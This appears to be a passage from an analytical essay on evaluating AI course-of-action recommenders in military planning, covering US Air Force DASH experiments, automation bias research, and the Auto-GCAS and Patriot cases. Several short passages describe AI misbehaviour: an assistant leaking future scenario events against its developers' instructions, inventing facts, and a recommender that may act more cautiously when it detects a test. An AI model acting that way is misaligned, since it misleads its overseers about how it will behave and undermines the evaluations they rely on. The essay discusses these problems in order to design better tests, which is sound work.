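A US Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) is the closest thing to a public trial of course-of-action recommenders. In each experiment, programmers spend a week or two building tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them in simulated combat. Most of the published figures come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for an Air Force command and control wing, so they are figures the Air Force chose to release.

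DASH-1, in April 2025, tested a step that comes before planning. The software had to work out which actions towards a given unit were possible, permissible and desirable, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Four company teams and one Air Force team took part. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. They decided in about a seventh of the time with the software. It responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid answers, and the Air Force described its errors as "on par" with human ones. The answers ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making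 ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

Everyone used the software second, after practicing on an earlier scenario, so some of the gain may have come from the practice. The usual precaution is to have half the participants start with the software and half without it.

**DASH-2.** In the second experiment, in July and August 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to pick the best available weapon system for destroying a given target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that leads the series, told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed.

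Official and unofficial accounts of the software's quality differ. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. General Claude said that not all of its plans were completely viable and that its errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

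Both accounts can be true, because software that writes far more plans makes far more errors at a similar error rate. Henley reports that two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and spotting some of the mistakes would take an officer who knew about infrared sensors and cloud. A human staff that wrote three plans with the same error rate would give its commander about one bad plan, and its members would know how they had arrived at it.

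The 70 percent figure comes from one of the tools. Henley adds that a single adjustment to that tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations above 90 percent. That may well be right, but the developers found the adjustment after seeing the problems, so only tests on new problems can confirm it.

### What 97 percent meant in DASH-3

DASH-3, in September 2025, required fuller plans. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. Their problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship, much like the invented frigate. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent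 of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid.

Henley gives no sample size, and the uncertainty about the best system's true rate of acceptable plans depends heavily on it. If 30 of 31 plans were acceptable, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 99.9 percent. If 291 of 300 were acceptable, it runs from about 94 to 99 percent.

The other systems' scores are also missing. The best of seven entrants will usually look better than it is. If all seven were really right 90 percent of the time and each produced 30 plans, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one got 29 or more right, a score of about 97 percent or higher. The human figure isn't inflated in this way because it describes typical performance rather than the best team's.

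Col. John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The team behind the best system had reformatted all of its data and converted the written passages into a form the software could use.

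This makes DASH-3 a reasonable test of a hurried staff with an unfamiliar problem, which is roughly the position of the frigate's staff. DASH-3 is a poor guide to what an experienced joint staff can do. How much a commander would gain by following the recommender depends partly on which kind of staff the commander has. The software's score also depends on whether somebody has time to tidy the data, and in a real operation an intelligence report may arrive without a standard format ten minutes before the decision.

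The simulation could not fully represent weather. Organisers announced its effects manually, such as an airfield closure, and Ohlund said weather was not a main focus. So the 97 percent figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described two months after DASH-2 began.

Henley does not define "viable", or say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written. A viable plan can still be incomplete or lose to the enemy. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as about "80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work.

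Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but it is hard to say how rare they are without knowing how many outputs the team checked. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

### MASH and the July 2026 DASH

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, a second ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces and produced a course of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Capt. Adam Sochia as saying that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time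 with the tool.

There are no published scores for the quality of the plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results. Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, one of the experiment's leaders, as saying she saw the number and quality of plans rise sharply in the second week. By then developers had changed the software in response to operators sitting next to them, and the operators had had a week's practice, so her remark does not show how much each contributed.

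Joining tools makes a track record harder to build. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time unless somebody catches a mistake. The Air Force also wants to swap one company's tool for another's as better ones appear. That is good for competition, but with seven tools for each of three functions there are 343 possible combinations. Each combination is a different recommender, so a good record for one is only indirect evidence about the rest.

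The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another DASH in July 2026, in which teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and scenario writers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire, partway through the problem. According to Henley, software measured runs with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed developers and operators the results, but she does not report them.

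Ohlund said the experiments now concentrate on game theory, with ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These problems are more like war than matching weapons to targets is. They are also harder to score, because competent evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is good. Future results will be more informative if the Air Force publishes how often its evaluators agree.

### Thunderforge

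In March 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, had given Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a system meant for working headquarters. It would combine Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft, and planners at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would get it first. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use the work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

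Neither the commands nor the Defense Innovation Unit appears to have published results. The only public figure comes from promotion for a Scale AI eBook. As relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, an independent research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster with the technology, and that their work was at least as good as control groups' work. The summary does not name the organisation or give the number of teams.

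Control groups are an improvement on DASH-1, but the advertising broadens the claim. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the saving to all strategic and operational planning time, although mission analysis is only one step of planning. If that step takes a quarter of the time, doing it 36 percent faster saves 9 percent overall. Neither version of the claim is about whether the resulting plans would work.

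### When good suggestions don't help

A plan can score well with evaluators without improving what people do. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), Price, Coutino and colleagues at the simulation company CAE and the British defence laboratory Dstl directly measured how an AI assistant affected people's actions. Participants guarded a simulated site, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and resolve threats such as intruders. The assistant, built from three OpenAI models, suggested the next step and answered questions.

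Ten CAE employees without military experience each did four ten-minute sessions, in a varied order, with and without the assistant and with few or many threats. In the busy sessions, 14 threats appeared, and some overlapped:

| Busy sessions | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

People with the assistant investigated about two fewer threats out of 14 than people without it, but resolved the same number. Eye-tracking showed that they spent around a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the site, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats. The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible but did not score their accuracy. If they had assessed only the suggestions, as the Air Force assessed plans in DASH-3, they would have concluded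 that the assistant was useful.

The assistant was also inconsistent. When asked where the main entrance was, it sometimes acknowledged that it lacked this information and sometimes invented a location on the north side, where there was water. Its information correctly listed only one armed unit among the available forces, but when a user asked for more, it replied that there were others.

The study tested only ten novices on a simple task, and its models are long out of date. Price and colleagues cite more favourable work by Goecks and Waytowich (2024), where language models produced courses of action as good as those from reinforcement learning, and better ones when people gave feedback. Newer models would probably invent fewer armed units. But a better model does not by itself reduce the time people spend reading its advice, so a track record needs to include both how the staff performs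 with the software and how evaluators rate its plans.

The assistant had access to the files that set up the scenario, and users found that they could ask it what would happen next and get the answer. The developers had instructed it not to reveal future events, but it sometimes did anyway. A recommender with that access could win every wargame by using information about future events, so its track record would not show whether it could recommend good courses of action without that information.

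### From wargame to war

Nagy takes his view of wargames from Peter Perla, who wrote in 1987 that their value is in exploring how human decisions affect war. People on both sides of a game react to each other and come across questions nobody had thought to ask. Nagy accepts that professional wargames do not predict the future or validate a course of action. Yet he would have the software count how often each chain of events led to success in games and report this frequency as the chance of success.

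That percentage describes the games, and it will be too high for a real battle if the red players are timid or the umpire's tables overstate the fighters' effectiveness. Wargames are better at finding a plan's weaknesses than at estimating its chance of success. A win for plan Alert shows that one red team didn't find a way to beat it, but if a red team defeats the plan by sinking the tug, the staff has learned of a real weakness, whatever the odds of such an attack.

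Simulations have a similar problem. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found few combat models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Engineers can measure how far a missile flies or how much fuel a fighter burns, and Nagy's stage 8 would supply such measurements, but engineers can't measure what an enemy admiral will decide. Plan Alert's estimated 81 percent chance of survival combines both kinds of quantity, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions about the enemy's decisions.

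More data would not remove all of this uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin. After enough tosses you can be sure that heads comes up half the time, but you still don't know what the next toss will be. They recommend extra scrutiny for any system that predicts outcomes, unless well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data support the prediction.

Real staffs also work with missing, late and contradictory reports, which wargames represent badly. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, says the service doesn't really know how to put the fog of war into its games, even for its own side. If a recommender always receives a correct count of its fighters in games, its track record doesn't cover situations where the count is wrong.

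Enemies also do things that nobody has played in a wargame. In a 1960 speech that Nagy quotes, Nimitz said that officers at the Naval War College had gamed the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics" near its end. Nagy uses this both to recommend wargames and to show their limits. Nimitz was speaking at the college, with hindsight, and his praise is weaker than it sounds, because people who play a war in enough different ways will play nearly everything that happens, along with much that doesn't. Software that generates 300 plans per problem will likewise cover most events, so a commander needs to know whether it ranked the right plan near the top beforehand.

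### Software that may act differently in a test

Unlike a rifle, a recommender built on a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, a problem Perla and Nimitz did not have. If it plans more cautiously when it detects a test, its wargame record will make it seem more cautious than it is when advising a commander.

A recommender that has only been used in wargames might also mistake a real crisis for another exercise and propose risks that make sense only when nobody can die.

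Testers can check whether the recommender behaves differently in exercises and live operations by giving it the same problem many times, labelled half the time as an exercise and half the time as a live operation. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a difference between the two labels counts only if it is larger than that variation. Changing the label may not be enough, because tidy data and round numbers can also reveal an exercise. It is safer to send exercise data through the systems that the staff uses in operations, with the usual errors and delays.

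### Making the record harder to earn

The simplest improvement is to test the recommender on scenarios that neither it nor its developers have seen. People who don't work for the supplier should write these scenarios, keep them on separate computers and retire each one after use. In the DASH experiments, developers watched operators use their tools and improved the tools on the spot. That is a sensible way to build software, but the final score should come from scenarios held back until development is finished.

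Scenario writers should also vary the conditions. Probasco and colleagues point out that models that predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They want testers to find out where a system works well and where it works badly, and to tell its users. For the frigate, that means running games in storms, without the radar aircraft, and against a kind of enemy missile that is not in the software's data.

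Red teams should be free to do whatever a real enemy could, and umpires should not rule out a realistic move to save a plan. Letting red teams study the recommender's earlier plans also helps, because a real enemy will learn from experience. If a plan works in 90 percent of the first games but only 60 percent after the red team has studied it for a month, the lower figure is the better guide to a long campaign.

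The US Air Force is bringing AI into the wargames themselves. In March 2026 it used a tool called WarMatrix in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*). Niewood, quoted by Losey, said the service plans to use the same AI tools for the red side as for the blue. Software opponents can play thousands of games, which would help provide the many trials needed to meet a high reliability requirement. But if the same program plays both sides, the enemy will miss whatever the recommender misses, such as the tug. Niewood himself said that adversaries may think differently. Some of the red teams should therefore be people, and some should use software from another source.

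Testers can also replay past operations, which have real enemies instead of invented ones. They give the recommender only what the staff knew at the time and compare its advice with what happened. This works badly for famous battles if the recommender uses a language model, because its training data includes how they ended. It might "predict" the attack on Midway from history books instead of Rochefort's intercepts. Testers can change the names and the map, or use operations that are secret or too recent for the training data. Even then, a replay can show whether the recommender identified the danger that mattered, but not whether its own plan would have worked, because history records only the outcome of the plan that was carried out.

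The recommender can also run alongside a human staff during real operations. It receives the same reports and records its advice with timestamps, and nobody in command sees the advice until later. The data, confusion and enemy are all real. But the commander follows the staff's plan, so the software's plan has a real outcome only when it matches the staff's, and in those cases it adds nothing to what the staff already proposed.

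A course of action contains many smaller predictions that are easier to check, such as how many fighters will be serviceable at dawn, when the enemy's boats will leave harbour and whether the radar aircraft can fly. If the software makes ten of these a day, it will make about 300 in a month, and roughly 80 percent of those it rated 80 percent likely should come true. The predictions are not independent, since one storm can make several of them wrong, and being right about aircraft does not prove that the software can plan. But an officer could compare each forecast with what happened the next morning, as Nimitz's staff did with the daily assessments from Rochefort's team before Midway.

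## Matching operators' reliance to the system's quality

People may use a recommender badly even if it has a good track record. Staff may follow the rare bad plan from software that is nearly always right, or keep rejecting good plans because they remember one mistake. The first error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The second is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine does better.

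### Counting both errors

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice. For example, the frigate's commander might order plan Alert because the software ranks it first, even though a storm has grounded the radar aircraft. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A log of accepted and rejected plans shows only errors of commission.

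Suppose evaluators review 100 of the recommender's plans without knowing what the staff did with them, and judge 80 of them good:

| | Staff accepted | Staff rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Bad plans | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The staff rejected 12 of the 80 good plans (15 percent) and accepted 8 of the 20 bad ones (40 percent). Dividing the 8 accepted bad plans by all 100 decisions would give only 8 percent, which would wrongly make the staff look careful. The overall acceptance rate of 76 percent is also misleading, because it seems to suit software that is right 80 percent of the time.

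The two errors also differ in severity. In the frigate's case, wrongly choosing Alert over Overhead lost 36 points, and wrongly rejecting Alert lost 20. At those rates, accepting the 8 bad plans lost 288 points in total and rejecting the 12 good ones lost 240.

A log can show signs of trouble before anyone has judged the plans. A staff that relies too much on the software may approve plans within seconds, seldom open the data behind them, and accept as many in conditions where the software has a poor record as in those where it has a good one. A staff that relies on it too little may rewrite most plans, or stop accepting them after one conspicuous failure. These signs are not conclusive, since an officer may quickly approve a plan that is obviously sound.

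Twenty bad plans are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 40 percent figure runs from 19 to 64 percent. The problem gets worse as the software improves. If 99 percent of its plans are good, the staff has to work through about 2,000 to see 20 bad ones.

### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by giving people questionnaires and watching what they do. In the Trust of Automated Systems Test, developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, people rate how much they agree with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements are about whether they understand the system and its limits, and others are about whether it performs well and they feel comfortable relying on it. If people give high ratings for performance but low ones for understanding, trainers can see that they may be relying on software whose limits they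 don't know. However, the test only records people's beliefs, which may be wrong.

To measure reliance, researchers usually record a person's answer before and after the advice. If the answer is a choice, they count how often people switch. If it is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an officer expects 20 minutes' warning of a raid, sees that the software predicts 40, and settles on 35, the officer has moved 15 minutes across a 20-minute gap and so given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of zero means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the officer adopted it in full. The formula doesn't show how much weight would have been wise.

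Rising trust scores do not by themselves show that operators' trust is warranted. Henley reports that operators in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment started out sceptical and grew more confident as they used the tools. Lt. Ashley Nguyen described some of the plans as about 80% solutions and reported trusting the tools more as a result. That may have been reasonable if Nguyen had expected less. But Nguyen also praised the tools for being easy to use and saving time, neither of which makes the plans any better.

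Suppose operators at first thought half the plans were good and by the end thought 95 percent were, when the true figure was 80. Their trust would be more accurate, 15 points too high instead of 30 too low, but they would now tend to accept bad plans rather than reject good ones. To tell whether the growing confidence in DASH-3 was a good thing, the organisers would need to know how often operators accepted good and bad plans at the start and at the end, which Henley doesn't report.

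People can also trust a machine more because it agrees with them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 263 civilians saw an AI's decisions about which casualties to treat first. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. None of the participants had medical training, so their agreement with the AI was poor evidence that it was right. A supplier could raise trust scores by tuning a recommender to propose what the staff already prefers, but such a recommender would be no help when the staff was wrong.

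### Who follows wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

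People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after receiving its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The switching rates alone don't establish that, because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, and some switches corrected a mistake. The average participant had also got only 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than guessing, so many had little judgement of their own to rely on. More convincing evidence comes from the people who had done badly in practice. Those with a stronger background in AI used the advice more accurately, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to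 nearly 70.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier questions, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views on and knowledge of AI. But the two groups' average scores for trust in AI were almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

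Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Relying more on a well-tested system is a good habit, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

The comparison can't show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets took the test three years later and had answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, compared with the civilians' 52 percent. Statistical adjustment may not remove the whole effect of the cadets' greater skill at the task.

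Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials in both groups, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. It is a share of all trials, including those with wrong advice, and it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. With 702 civilians, five easier questions each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials in total. The analysis contains 1,592, far more than if it had kept only disagreements. When the AI agreed with participants who were already right, they had no reason to switch, so keeping their answer does not show aversion.

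*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides better evidence of aversion. Participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This complicates Nagy's idea of earning trust through performance, since any accurate record includes failures.

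*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with findings of algorithm aversion if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust after seeing them err. Operators might therefore trust a new recommender too much at first and too little after its first bad plan.

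A very good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, cites an argument that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

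The claim that complacency cancels out improvements in a recommender seems exaggerated. Suppose the share of good plans it recommends rises from 90 to 98 percent, but the staff becomes so complacent that it accepts 80 percent of the bad plans instead of 40 percent. The staff would then follow 1.6 bad plans per 100 recommendations, down from 4. Complacency could cancel out the improvement only if the remaining bad plans did considerably more harm than the earlier ones.

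### What officers say they trust

The cadets in these experiments will not command a large force for decades. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey of officers much closer to doing so. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, asked nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to each rate nine imaginary AI technologies. He randomly varied nine features, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and how many civilians died, to estimate the effect of each.

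*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' average trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for technologies that killed the most civilians. Officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

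Nearly 500 cadets training at universities took a similar survey a month later. They trusted AI more than the officers did, much as younger people did in the survey that Konaev and colleagues reported. They were also more willing to work with less accurate technologies, particularly if these contributed most to the mission.

These surveys show which features officers value, but not how they would treat a recommended plan. No respondent received wrong advice or had to act on anything. The scenario described a new AI technology that the Army had adopted for a large war, and the listed features fit a drone better than planning software. Lushenko presents the same results as evidence about fighting alongside machines in one article and about strategic decisions in the other. Officers may also give a low rating to a technology that kills many civilians because they disapprove of it, rather than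 because they doubt it would work as expected.

### How pilots came to trust a system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, continually compares an F-16 fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands back control.

According to *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, engineers had been developing the system since 1983 or earlier, and it met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. Pilots had some reason to object, because a fighter that pulls up unnecessarily can spoil an attack or expose itself to an enemy it was flying low to avoid.

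The designers therefore treated needless interventions as a central problem. They made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so that it would rarely interfere with a pilot who was in control. They also chose an escape manoeuvre close to the one pilots would fly themselves. Test pilots' trust depended on both features and on training that let them see the system work and check its reliability.

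The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16s in 2013. The U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first save credited to the system kept an aircraft from hitting the ground in Syria. In another case, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. By May 2017 there were four confirmed saves.

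The Air Force also studied pilots' trust as the system entered service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of that research. According to the ASASI slides, trust grew because of such interviews and surveys, the system's visibility and transparency, and repeated improvements in its design.

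Four saves are a tiny sample for estimating a success rate, and they don't show how often the system failed to act. They were persuasive because it was clear what would have happened without the system. If an unconscious pilot's aircraft is heading for the ground, nobody needs a simulation to know that it will crash unless the system pulls it up.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

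On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft sent no signal identifying it as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew. On 2 April a Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

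British investigators found that the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and the battery could not easily check with other units because it lacked its full communications. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings.

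The crews deferred to the machine, but their trust was only part of the reason. They had few independent facts to check the on-screen classification against, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. An organisation largely determines what its operators will decide when it gives them a minute to decide, a default and no second source of information.

The crews also needed to know how often an alarm was true in that particular war, which is different from how often the system was right. Suppose a radar tracks 10,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. The system recognises every missile but mistakes 0.2 percent of the aircraft for missiles. It is right 99.8 percent of the time, yet about 20 of its 30 alarms are false, and a crew that has heard only the 99.8 percent figure will trust the alarms and fire.

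### How far the two cases resemble planning

Both systems deal with events that last seconds, and their results are soon clear. The result of a recommended plan may come days later, and the staff never tries the plan it rejected. Even when the result is known, success or failure doesn't settle whether the plan was good. Pfaff therefore considers reliability a suitable standard for software that identifies vehicles, since someone can in principle check the answer, but a poor one for software that proposes plans or predicts an enemy's intentions.

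Pfaff would have commanders judge the "fit" of the whole team of people and machines. They would ask whether the team notices and presents what matters, whether its explanations of events are plausible and useful, and whether it revises them as events unfold. This is a sensible way to run a headquarters, and it covers failures that scoring the software alone would miss. But a staff that judges plans by plausibility can accept a bad plan because it reads well. The staff still needs some checks that could prove it wrong, such as comparing each plan's forecasts of weather, aircraft and warning times with what happens.

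The staff sees results only for plans it carries out, so it is more likely to notice that it accepts too many plans than that it rejects too many. An officer who accepts too many will eventually see some fail, but one who rejects every plan that relies on the radar aircraft will never find out how many would have worked, and can keep rejecting them indefinitely.

Planners can still learn from both cases. Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS partly because it rarely intervened, and a recommender could similarly interrupt the staff only when its plan beats theirs by an agreed margin. The Patriot case is a warning about defaults. If the software's first choice goes into the draft orders unless somebody objects, a tired staff may adopt it without anyone deciding to.

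### Practices that help

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Officers can write down their preferred plan, and how likely they think it is to succeed, before they open the recommender's. This records a judgement the software hasn't influenced and makes every disagreement visible in the log. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it doesn't show how much the practice reduces errors. The practice may also make some people stick to their first answer. The frigate's staff would need only a few minutes to write three lines giving a plan, its main risk and a rough chance of success.

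Instructors can train operators on known failures by mixing bad plans with good ones, using mistakes the software has really made, such as choosing an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Errors are rare in real use, but this way a class can see 20 bad plans in a week instead of waiting for 2,000 recommendations. Instructors should also count rejecting a good plan as a mistake, or trainees will learn to reject everything. They should tell trainees how common bad plans are in real use, because a week with software that is wrong half the time will make them too suspicious of software that is wrong one time in 20.

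Each officer should see how the plans they accepted turned out. Evaluators should also run the plans the officer rejected in a wargame and show the officer the results. Seeing the software's errors may make officers averse to using it, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with other algorithms, so evaluators should also show them the staff's own errors on the same problems. That may not be enough, since people in those experiments avoided algorithms even after seeing them outperform a human.

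Operators may rely more on a system's advice if they can change it. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Staff officers already modify plans, but a small change can ruin a good plan, for example by using fuel that another part of it needs. The software should therefore recheck limits such as fuel after each edit and score edited plans separately in the log.

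Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, points out in *Trust but Verify* that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late, but he adds that a flawed decision made instantly is still flawed. If software writes a plan in under a minute that used to take the staff 19 minutes, the commander can set aside five of the saved minutes for checking and still decide much sooner. Unless commanders reserve a fixed amount of time for checking, they will probably spend the saved time on the next task.

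### Whether reliance erodes command judgement

All of these practices assume that officers can recognise a bad plan, but some observers fear that officers will lose this ability. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces to new technology, says that people who use AI more use their brains "in a different way". He wants commanders to remain able to criticise what AI shows them. Pfaff warns that mental skills can decay and become too difficult to regain when people need them.

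Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz to develop the worry. He held that a commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly see what matters in a confused situation. Officers acquire this ability by making their own judgements, so those who defer to software from the start of their careers may never acquire it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to write accounts of their reasoning for others to audit, challenge plans in organised sessions, and stay able to work without the software.

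One reply is that command is changing and will need different skills. Balis and O'Neill argue that future commanders must understand AI well enough to work with it and to challenge it, and that armed forces will have to rethink training, careers and headquarters to produce such commanders. Software could also give officers more practice, because a staff that can play out ten plans in a day, against an opponent that responds to each one, will meet more situations than a staff that spends the day drafting a single plan.

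That reply works only if officers do the thinking themselves. Someone who watches software play ten games and approves the winner gets very little practice. Losing some skills may be harmless. Few commanders need to calculate fuel by hand, but they need to notice when a plan depends on an aircraft that cannot fly tonight.

The evidence for skill erosion among military planners is still mostly argument and analogy, but a headquarters can test for it. Several times a year, officers can plan without the software, and outside evaluators can score the plans without knowing when each was written. If the unaided plans get worse from year to year while the aided ones hold steady, the staff is losing the skill it needs to catch the software's mistakes.

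## How an adversary can attack trust in the system

An enemy can deprive a staff of good advice by making officers afraid to use the software, even without corrupting it. Nagy notes in passing that someone who wants to disrupt an opponent's decisions may try to make using AI seem riskier to that opponent. He offers his nine stages partly as protection when an adversary is "actively working to create mistrust", but he doesn't describe such an attack or show that a good record would withstand it.

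The frigate's enemy could attack the staff's trust in several ways:

| What the enemy tries to do | Example | Mistake the staff may make |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system wrong | Decoys in the north draw the fighters away from the missile boats in the east | Following bad advice |
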